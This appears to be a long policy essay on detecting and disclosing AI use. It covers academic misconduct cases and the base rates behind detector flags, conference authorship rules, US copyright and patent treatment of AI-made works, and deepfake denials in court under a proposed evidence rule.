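People can also disguise AI writing deliberately. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, the three commercial detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to fool detectors. Pangram and GPTZero then caught fewer than 4% of them.

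Karr and colleagues also asked an AI to improve the prose of human abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38–49% of the edited abstracts and Pangram 64–80%, although neither had flagged any of the unedited abstracts from before 2016. An honest author who asks an AI to polish a draft could therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who has an AI write everything and then disguises it. But the prompt asked the AI to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried lighter edits such as proofreading on ten short passages, Pangram flagged none.

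Teachers cannot safely rely on instinct to spot AI writing. In a small study, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, people gave a clear verdict on 18 human-written texts and wrongly attributed 13 of them to AI.

### What a flag means

Even with an accurate detector, the chance that a flagged essay was written with AI depends on how common AI use is in the class. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows the results if students used AI to write 20% of the essays and if they used it to write 2%.

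| | 20% of essays are AI-written | 2% of essays are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 2,000 | 200 |
| Human-written essays | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 160 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written | 95% | 62% |
| AI-written essays that the detector misses | 400 | 40 |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. But when AI use is rare, there are fewer AI-written essays to catch and more human ones to flag by mistake, so 38% of the flagged students are innocent. A university seldom knows which column applies to it. A lecturer who takes a 1% false positive rate to mean that a flagged student is 99% certain to have used AI would be wrong in both cases.

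A denial is weak evidence because honest and dishonest students both have reason to make one. If all 258 flagged students in the second column deny using AI, the chance that any one of them used it is still 62%. If half of the 160 AI users confess, the 178 students who deny it include the other 80, and the chance falls to 45%. A denial is therefore informative only if many AI users confess, and they would soon stop confessing if the university believed every denial.

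A much lower false positive rate would help more. At the rate Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, one in 5,000, the detector would wrongly flag about two of the 9,800 human essays, and about 99% of flags would be correct. Their sample was too small to rule out a rate five times higher, but even then roughly 94% of flags would be correct. They also tested abstracts that had been through a journal's editors, and student essays may give different results.

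Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions decide how many false accusations they will tolerate, then choose a detector that stays within that limit. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a 0.5% limit without becoming less accurate. The choice also depends on what counts as AI writing. Some detectors can label a text "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found more false positives in essays from before ChatGPT when it counted that label as AI use.

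A second detector is not a fully independent check either. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero scores rose and fell together, so a style that produces a wrong result in one may also do so in the other.

### Evidence besides detectors

According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the OIA has criticised universities for relying too heavily on detectors, and told them to consider whether the software is biased against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English. Many universities also look at other evidence. Falmouth University, for example, lists viva reports, samples of earlier work and a second assessor's opinion alongside detector reports. The table compares four common kinds of evidence.

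| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could get around it | The burden on honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft history | The text developed over time | Copy out an AI's text by hand, or have an AI write several drafts | They must have kept their drafts |
| Oral examination | The person understands the work now | Study the AI's text beforehand | Nerves, poor memory or weak spoken English can look like guilt |
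| Supervised work | The person can do similar work without AI | Memorise an AI's answer or hide a device | Time pressure, and the need for special arrangements |
| Source check | The sources exist and support the text | Have the AI use real sources | Careless citations can look like inventions |

Draft histories come closest to showing how someone produced a text, but examiners may not find them convincing. According to the OIA's summary of one case, a postgraduate gave a university earlier versions of an essay and details of the sources behind its apparently invented references, but the university still found the student guilty. People who never expected an accusation may also have kept only the final file.

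In an oral examination, or viva, the examiner can follow up an evasive answer. A viva produced the admission in the dissertation case, and in another OIA case it led a university to find that a student had colluded with somebody as well as used AI. But a student who cannot explain an essay may still have written it. The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student who had done badly in a viva and said that a long delay since submission had affected their recall. Holding the viva within days of submission would help with forgetting, but not with anxiety. In a further OIA case, an autistic student had told the university that anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement would prevent them from attending a hearing.

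Supervised work is better for setting grades than for investigating a submitted essay. A student may write worse in an exam hall than at home for many reasons, so a gap between the two proves little. But if most of the grade depends on supervised work, the university has less need to know who wrote the rest. The drawback is that long projects such as dissertations don't fit into an exam, and a course that tests only what does fit may stop teaching students to do them.

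Checking sources takes little effort and can help either side. It exposed the board's mistake in the Groningen case. Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a court upheld a master's student's dismissal over a thesis with AI use and fabricated references. A university could punish someone for citing a fake source, whether or not an AI made it up, as courts do with lawyers. Real sources are only weak evidence of who wrote the text, and they will become weaker evidence as models invent fewer references.

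The OIA cases illustrate these problems but cannot show how common they are. The ombudsman reports in *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* that it still receives few such complaints, and it normally hears only from students whose universities ruled against them.

### Why an AI cannot be an author

Publishers disagree about how much researchers may use AI, but they widely agree that an AI cannot be an author. The computer science conferences STOC, ITCS and FAccT reserve authorship for humans. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, link this rule to responsibility, since the human authors must answer for the whole paper, including any text that an AI wrote.

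An author has to approve the final version, declare conflicts of interest, answer critics and correct mistakes, and can lose a career over fraud. An AI cannot do these things in its own right or suffer the consequences. If researchers could list one as a co-author, they could also try to blame it for a fabricated result, and the journal would have nobody to hold to account for that part of the paper. (Whether an AI can be an author in law is a separate question about copyright.)

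The rule that only people can be authors settles who is responsible for a paper, but it can give them credit for work an AI did. If an AI finds a proof and two people tidy it up, only the two people are listed as authors. Readers learn about the AI's part only if the authors disclose it.

### What authors must disclose, and what they do disclose

Readers and reviewers have good reasons to want to know how researchers used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which examines how authors write disclosure statements, draws on ethical arguments from fairness, accountability and scientific integrity. Other scientists may need to know which model analysed the data before they can repeat the analysis. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the literature review can check it more closely for claims that sound right but don't match the sources. The computer scientist Uriel Feige (2026) proposes letting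 researchers use any AI tool but requiring them to state how far AI was involved.

Most rules require authors to disclose only substantial uses of AI. FAccT banned AI-generated text in its 2026 papers but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose substantive uses, such as generating ideas. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to disclose substantive use, but exempts small improvements to the grammar and clarity of their own text. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science conferences, no longer expects authors to disclose every use of a language model. Its authorship policy, as quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, focuses on responsible use instead. These exemptions spare authors pointless paperwork, but they also let someone describe heavy rewriting as help with clarity.

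Compliance with journals' AI disclosure rules appears to be very poor. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, and most of these policies required disclosure. Yet only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. Many of the others did not need to, because their authors did not use AI or used it only in exempt ways. But if just 5% of the papers had needed to disclose AI use, about 3,750 should have done so, and only 2% of those did. AI writing also grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

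*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a similar gap between detected and disclosed AI use at *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. A detector found AI text in 11.2% of the journal's articles by March 2025, though few authors had disclosed any. In months before generative AI became popular, the same detector had flagged at most 2.2% of articles, so most of the later flags were probably correct. But it flagged only 40% of the articles whose authors disclosed AI use. Some of those authors may have used AI too lightly for the detector to flag, so a detector cannot reliably confirm an honest disclosure or refute a false denial.

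Authors disclose AI use much more often at some conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. EMNLP asks authors about AI in a checklist, and a direct question is harder to overlook than a line in a journal's guidelines, but the fields and years also differ from those He and Bu studied. The statements may not reveal much either, since 95 of the ICLR submissions used identical wording. Authors may prefer a bland statement because knowing that AI was involved can make readers trust the work less.

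### Punishing a false declaration

In 2026 the track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, at NeurIPS (2026) tried to enforce its authors' declarations. It allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and authors had to say how they had used it. The organisers then had Pangram examine passages of about 100 words in each paper and calculated the share that it flagged. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions without review:

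- 77 because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages.
- 79 because it flagged at least 80% and there were other grounds for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors.
- 22 because it flagged at least 50% and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

The last group shows how a declaration could change the outcome. A paper with 60% of its text flagged by Pangram could go on to review if its authors had admitted some AI use, but not if they had denied it. This gives authors a reason to be honest, but also to admit only to "copy-editing", whatever they did, much as Hersh did in *Fletcher*. The rule is hard on authors who truthfully deny using AI but get a wrongly high score, because the organisers did not normally allow appeals in these three groups. They thought such errors very unlikely, partly because Pangram had given none of 159 conference papers from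 2022 a score of 50% or more.

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without other grounds for suspicion. Their authors could appeal by supplying an online version history with three points marked: before AI edits, just after the heaviest ones, and as submitted. They had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a human had checked its changes. The organisers argued that this burden should fall on authors who use AI heavily, not on reviewers. However, an honest author whose writing program keeps no history might have little to show, and a dishonest one could invent a convincing sequence of drafts.

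### Testing understanding instead

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, takes a different approach for its 2027 meeting. It lets authors, reviewers and its programme committee use AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the worry that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the solution. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, where researchers are meant to learn from each other. They could also swamp the committee with papers, so each person may submit at most five, under their own name, and the conference posts every paper publicly.

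Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties they overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a human author must appear and give the talk. The conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors don't send a video by the deadline. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

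This test does not depend on anyone admitting to AI use, so nobody gains by lying about it. An author who relied heavily on AI can pass if they understand the result, and denying AI use doesn't protect an author who can't explain the proof.

But the video is easier to fake than a viva. An author can read out an AI-written script and record it as many times as necessary, without having to answer questions. Only one author has to speak, so co-authors who don't understand the proof can avoid appearing. The rules forbid AI-generated likenesses, but reviewers might not notice one. A short live conversation about the proof would be harder to fake but would take far more time to arrange.

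STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, so watching every video would take between 555 and 830 hours at the suggested length. Reviewers do not have to watch them. The committee expects to use them mainly when it suspects that authors don't understand their paper. This saves time, but the biases that affect other accusations could also affect whom the committee suspects. An author with a strong accent or a stammer may also explain a correct proof badly. STOC tries to limit this problem by ignoring production quality and letting authors ask for exemptions.

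STOC calls its rules an experiment, and it will not announce its decisions until February 2027. Even if the videos work well, they can't show who found a proof. Someone who studied an AI's argument for a week might explain it as clearly as someone who spent a year devising it. STOC therefore still asks authors to describe how they used AI, and it has to trust them to do so accurately. It suggests that every paper include a paragraph on this, even if the authors used no AI.

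## Why does AI involvement matter to copyright and patent claims?

In American law, copyright protects only what a human created, and a patent requires a human inventor. AI involvement can therefore determine whether anyone owns a work, whereas a journal that refuses to list an AI as an author can still publish the paper. An illustrator who hides that an AI drew her book cover may even get an official copyright certificate naming her as its author.

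People own the copyright in a work as soon as they create it, even if they don't register it. But the owner of an American work generally has to register it before suing anyone for copying it. If the owner registers within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the certificate is accurate. Anyone challenging the copyright then needs evidence that the named author did not create the work. An illustrator who hides an AI's contribution gets this presumption for the AI's part too.

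### What applicants must tell the Copyright Office

Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material and briefly explain what the human author contributed, according to Jenner & Block's *Copyright Registration for Works Containing AI-Generated Material*. The National Law Review adds that applicants must exclude any AI material that is more than trivial (*de minimis*) and should not list the AI or its maker as an author. Anyone who failed to disclose AI material in an earlier application should correct the record.

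The exclusion, called a disclaimer, can be a few words long. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief, says applicants need not list their tools or work out how much each one contributed. The Office has long required similar disclaimers for other material an applicant cannot claim, such as the text of an old novel in a newly illustrated edition. An author who uses AI only as an aid keeps the copyright in what they write.

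*Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations under this guidance by April 2026. No replacement for the guidance is publicly known.

### Three applicants

In 2019, computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court reasoned that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, since copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can exercise some rights after the author's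 death.

Thaler also argued that he himself was the author, because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit would not consider this argument because he had given it up before the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal without giving reasons. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the human-authorship rule in a later case.

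Kris Kashtanova registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022 without telling the US Copyright Office that Midjourney, an AI image generator, had produced the pictures. Midjourney's name appeared on the cover, but the Office said an examiner could not tell from this that an AI had made any of the work. The Office found out from Kashtanova's social media posts and began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only a tool. In February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the images, but not the images themselves.

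Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition in Colorado. His 2022 copyright application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage. When an examiner asked, Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one image, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He refused to reveal the prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick.

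The examiner offered to register Allen's own additions if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen declined, and the Office refused his application, then upheld the refusal both times he asked it to reconsider. He then sued. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* quotes his claim to "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in the image. He compares Midjourney to a camera and argues that photographers can own pictures that depend partly on luck.

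The Office replies that a photographer can choose the pose, lighting and background, whereas Midjourney generated most such details in Allen's image. It compares his prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist, which do not make the customer the author. In one of its examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. Allen's prompts may have been far more detailed, but he weakened that argument by withholding them.

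The Office also argues that nothing in the record shows Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. This argument may not apply to later software. The Office accepts that some image generators released in 2025 let users revise a picture step by step, but says Allen's case does not concern those generators.

| Applicant | Main argument | Decision | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
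| Thaler | A machine can be an author | The Office refused registration, and the courts agreed | The Supreme Court declined the case in March 2026 |
| Kashtanova | Midjourney was only a tool | The Office registered the text and arrangement but not the images | No change since 2023 is publicly known |
| Allen | His prompts and edits made him the author | The Office refused registration because he would not disclaim the AI image | Both sides have asked the court for judgment, and no ruling is publicly known |

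### How undisclosed AI use comes to light

The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. It discovered Kashtanova's and Allen's AI use because both had attracted publicity. It would be much less likely to notice that a little-known illustrator had used AI to generate a few greeting cards.

A lawsuit can also expose a copyright owner's hidden AI use, because a defendant who shows that an AI made the work may escape liability. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June 2026 a judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., which are suing Midjourney, to hand over some data on their own use of AI. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or legally protected. The order does not mean that the studios misled the Copyright Office.

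A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Lying about an important fact in an application is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500. But the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that an honest mistake about the facts or the law does not invalidate a registration. An applicant could therefore claim they sincerely believed that heavy editing made an AI's picture their own.

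Such an applicant may lose little if the AI use is discovered. Kashtanova lost protection for the images, but an honest application would not have protected them either. When lying adds almost no penalty, even a small gain makes hiding AI use worthwhile. The penalty is larger if the AI use is discovered during a lawsuit. An owner whose registration fails may lose the right to statutory damages, even for the parts that a human created. Those damages can reach $150,000 per work and require no proof of financial loss.

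Small human edits are especially hard to assess afterwards, because a finished picture does not show whether the artist or the AI made a particular change. Kashtanova said that some of the comic's images included human edits. The Office decided that changes to the heroine's mouth were too minor for copyright protection, but said that more substantial edits could qualify.

Allen supplied the original Midjourney image, so the Office could see that the poses, composition and lighting had barely changed. If he had kept only the final version, he could have claimed to have done far more. An honest artist who kept only the final version would have trouble proving that her edits were substantial.

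### Patent applicants get fewer questions

Thaler also tried to patent inventions that he credited to another AI system, DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that only a human can be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies that ruling and replaces guidance from February 2024. Garg and Chagoya Cortés treated the 2025 guidance as current in March 2026 in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, and no replacement is publicly known.

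The guidance uses the traditional test of conception, under which an inventor must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The 2024 guidance had instead used a test for joint inventors, which requires, among other things, that each person make a significant contribution. The Patent Office dropped that test for one person working with an AI, because an AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor.

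Suppose a chemist has only a goal, and asks an AI for a drug that blocks a particular protein. If the AI names a molecule and she immediately understands how to make it, it is unclear whether she conceived the invention or just read about it. The Patent Office compares AI to laboratory equipment and lets inventors take ideas from other sources, but it does not say whether understanding a complete answer from an AI counts as conceiving it.

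Patent examiners must reject any application that lists an AI as an inventor, but they generally presume that the people named are the real inventors. The guidance does not require applicants to say whether they used AI, so the chemist could leave it out without denying anything. She would still have to declare that she was an inventor, and a wilfully false declaration can bring a fine or up to five years in prison.

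If the chemist sued a company for infringement, the company could demand her chats with the AI and try to show that no human had conceived the molecule. If it succeeded, she could lose that part of the patent. But the chats could also save her patent if one of her prompts had already described the molecule precisely.

### Blaming an AI for copying

People accused of copying someone else's work have the opposite incentive, to say that an AI chose the material. This usually won't defeat the claim, because copyright infringement in the United States is a strict liability offense. The owner has to prove copying, often by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, but doesn't have to prove fault. A designer who sells prints of an AI image that closely copies a poster can be liable even if she has never seen the poster.

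She might argue that the AI had not copied the poster, since creating a similar work independently is not infringement. That argument would be harder to make if the AI's developer had trained it on the poster, though the law is unsettled on how far access through training data counts against a user.

Blaming the AI is more likely to reduce what she pays. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can lower the award to $200 if she had no reason to think she was infringing, or raise it to as much as $150,000 if she infringed wilfully. She therefore has a reason to say the AI produced the likeness unprompted, whether or not it did. Her prompts could disprove this if she asked for something like the poster.

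Using AI can also look like a way to get around a refusal of permission. Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, alleges that Tesla used AI to imitate a scene from the film after Alcon refused to let Tesla use it. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court thought it too early to rule on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The court has not found that Tesla infringed copyright.

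Accusing someone of using AI does not prove copying either. In July 2026 a judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to base book covers on his artwork. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art.

A company that makes an AI may try to shift responsibility for copying to its users. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Midjourney wants to narrow the studios' lawsuit using a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for copying by their customers. The studios reply that they can still sue a company for intentionally promoting infringement. Even if Midjourney wins this argument, a user who publishes an infringing picture could still be liable.

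### Does the human-authorship rule reward silence?

Supporters of the rule against copyrighting AI-generated work think it protects people who create their own. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office warned that large amounts of cheap AI material could crowd out human work, and it saw no good case for giving AI output more protection. The rule gives a publisher a reason to hire an illustrator, because rivals could freely copy an AI-generated cover.

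But the publisher has less reason to hire anyone if it can generate the cover with AI and not disclose it. Thaler told the Office that a machine had made his picture and got no protection. If he had claimed to have painted it himself, the Office might never have questioned him.

Allen presents the Copyright Office's refusal to register his picture as a penalty for using AI. The Office answers that he could probably have registered it by disclaiming the Midjourney image. This is a fair answer for people whose own contribution is large, such as a novelist who disclaims two AI-written paragraphs and keeps the copyright in the rest of the book. Disclaiming does little for someone selling a single generated picture, who would have to disclaim the part that buyers want.

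The registration figures partly support both sides. The Office had registered hundreds of works with AI material by January 2025 and more than 6,000 by April 2026, so a growing number of applicants disclose it. But at half a million applications a year, the Office would have received roughly 1.5 million between March 2023 and April 2026, and the 6,000 registrations are only about 0.4% of that. Some applicants are probably hiding AI use, but no one can tell how many from this figure, because many works contain no AI material or only a trivial amount.

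Lawsuits are an even worse guide, because someone who successfully hides AI use leaves no dispute to study. The Office could learn more by choosing registrations at random and asking for drafts and prompts.

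## What happens when genuine evidence is called AI-made?

Someone caught misbehaving on a genuine recording may claim that it is a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The motive is the opposite of that of an illustrator who hides an AI's part in a picture so that people think she made it. Calling the recording fake also goes further than blaming an AI for a decision, because people who believe the claim will conclude that the misconduct never happened and that nobody is responsible.

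Suppose the tenant had recorded the lettings manager saying that he never lets flats to single mothers. He could claim that she had cloned his voice with AI, and she might have trouble proving that she had not.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this advantage the liar's dividend. When few people could fake a convincing recording, denying a clear one usually failed. As fakes become more believable, false denials do too, and the liar does not have to make a fake or prove that anyone else did. Warning the public about deepfakes can therefore backfire, because Chesney and Citron predict that "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt" real evidence (quoted in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship).

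Even a perfectly rational audience could fall for this. As with students accused of using AI, the audience learns nothing from a denial that everyone would make, so they must rely on how common fakes are. They can be 99.9% sure that this recording is real if one in 1,000 such recordings is fake, but only 80% sure if one in five is, which would be too little to convict anyone if the recording were the only evidence.

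### Experiments on politicians

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the main experiments on whether the tactic works. In 2021 and 2022 they recruited 15,287 American adults for five studies. Participants read about a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by a politician who had since left office. In two of the studies, some watched a video of the remark instead. Some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version of this response stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another accused political opponents of a smear.

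The lies worked against written stories. In the first study, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a false claim. Across the studies, the two versions raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, and they won over some voters from the opposing party as well as the politician's own. Neither version worked against video in the first study. When the researchers repeated it in November 2022, the version blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the other still did not work.

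These results are limited evidence about AI, because only the politicians in the videos claimed that someone had made a deepfake. Those in the written stories called the story false, as politicians did long before AI. In a further study, alleging misinformation raised support slightly more than apologising did, but not reliably more than a simple denial did. The researchers also found some evidence that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

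Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a larger effect for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake, both invented for the experiment. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 among participants who read the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

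Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier videos may have resisted denial because participants were somewhat familiar with half of them, and people tend to trust what they have seen before. But their own study lacked a comparison group that saw no response, so the gap may come as much from the apology as from the lie. An apology confirms the allegation, and people may reasonably think less of a politician who admits to it. Participants' belief that someone had manipulated the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). The German participants also did not know the politicians and could not vote for them.

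### Raising doubts in court

A judge can demand more from someone who calls a recording fake than a voter can, but lawyers may try to raise doubts about a recording without directly calling it fake. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in California while its Autopilot software was steering. His family sued Tesla and wanted to question Elon Musk about his public statements on the software, including a 2016 interview in which he said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person could.

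Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details of the statements and that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. They used these claims to avoid confirming that the recordings were genuine and to resist having him questioned under oath. But they did not claim that the 2016 interview was fake or identify anything in it that AI had altered. Deepfakes of Musk did exist, so the lawyers could use a true statement to cast doubt on a genuine interview.

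In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument deeply troubling. She reasoned that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by saying the recording might be a deepfake. She proposed ordering Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later, so no jury considered the recordings.

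A similar suggestion had less success in *United States v. Reffitt* and *United States v. Doolin*, two trials over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The defence in each case raised the possibility that AI had created or altered video evidence, and both defendants were convicted. The tactic was unlikely to work because a faked video of one man would have had to be consistent with footage from police, journalists and other rioters.

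Courts can also stop a lawyer from casting doubt on recordings in general. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes rule changes for American federal courts, cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defense lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

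Canadian judges have received similar advice. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Kyla Lee, 2026) explains that the Council tells judges not to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it without considering it either. It mentions *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

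New York's highest court may have moved in the other direction. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks the court's ruling makes the party who offers a video show that it is not a deepfake, even when nobody has given a reason to suspect one (memo in the committee's agenda book, 2026). If he is right, a liar in New York could burden an honest opponent merely by suggesting that a video might be a deepfake.

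### When the evidence really is fake

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs offered AI-made video as genuine. One clip seemed to show a witness giving testimony, but her voice was monotonous, her face was blurred and her expressions repeated every few seconds. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that the clip was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs objected that the judge had suspected AI use without proving it, but she refused to change her decision.

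The video's metadata, the information a device stores with a file, also counted against the plaintiffs. According to an account in the committee's agenda book, it identified the camera as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' explanation of the video required features found only on an iPhone 15 or later. A more careful forger could have changed the metadata and used better software, so the case is reassuring only about clumsy fakes.

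People manipulated recordings before AI existed, and a party who knowingly offers a fake as evidence deserves punishment whatever tool made it. Deciding whether a recording is fake is harder, because a party who calls it fake may be exposing a forgery or lying about genuine evidence.

### How a recording gets before a jury

A party who offers a recording must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold. The judge decides only whether the party has offered enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine.

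In federal court, the tenant could normally meet this test by testifying that she recorded the manager and that the voice is his. The jury would then hear the recording and his denial, and decide whom to believe. A forger willing to lie under oath can often pass the same test, which worries people who expect many more fakes.

The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would raise the threshold, but only for recordings and other items that someone has given a court good reason to doubt. It has three steps:

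1. **The challenge.** A party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough. The challenger must normally warn the other side before the trial.
2. **The reply.** If the challenger succeeds, the burden moves to the party offering the item, who must show that it is more likely than not authentic. If the challenger fails, the ordinary low threshold applies.
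3. **The decision.** The judge decides whether the reply is good enough, and excludes the item if it is not. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

The draft's explanatory note adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not usually be enough at the second step, because a good fake could fool the witness too. That makes sense for a bystander who recognises an event in someone else's video, but less so for the tenant, who cannot be mistaken about whether she made a recording herself. She could be lying, but the judge can assess that as with any other witness.

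Capra has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary on the draft, sets out all eight:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in the sound or its timing
- known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item
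- independent evidence that contradicts it

Brinsa points out that at most two of these concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The rest depend on the file's history and the surrounding facts. This may be sensible, since people cannot reliably spot good fakes. At a committee meeting in October 2026, a lawyer from OpenAI said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. A product director from Meta said that humans could not tell recent models' output from authentic material. These were opinions, but both panellists work on labelling AI-made media, and neither company gains much from admitting the problem.

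### Could a liar use the rule?

A low threshold for challenges makes it easy to claim falsely that genuine evidence is fabricated. The manager could swear that he never made the remark about single mothers. If his word alone is enough evidence of fabrication, the tenant must then prove that the recording is real, and her own word may not be enough. He could be charged with perjury for lying under oath, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he had lied without first proving that the recording was real.

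The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial would be enough. Federal judges disagree about how much a challenger should have to show, according to a survey summarised in Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Of the 679 judges who said what they would require, 42% would accept minimal evidence, such as an affidavit (a written statement under oath) or a technical sign of fakery, 35% would want a reasonable argument, and 3% would insist on an expert.

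The tenant would be in a worse position if she had sent the recording to a friend through an app that strips metadata, and then lost the phone. The manager could cite the missing metadata and missing original as signs of fabrication, although many honest people handle their files this way. If the judge thought the recording was as likely to be fake as real, the judge would exclude it, because the tenant would have the burden of proving it genuine. Under the present rule, the jury could still have heard it.

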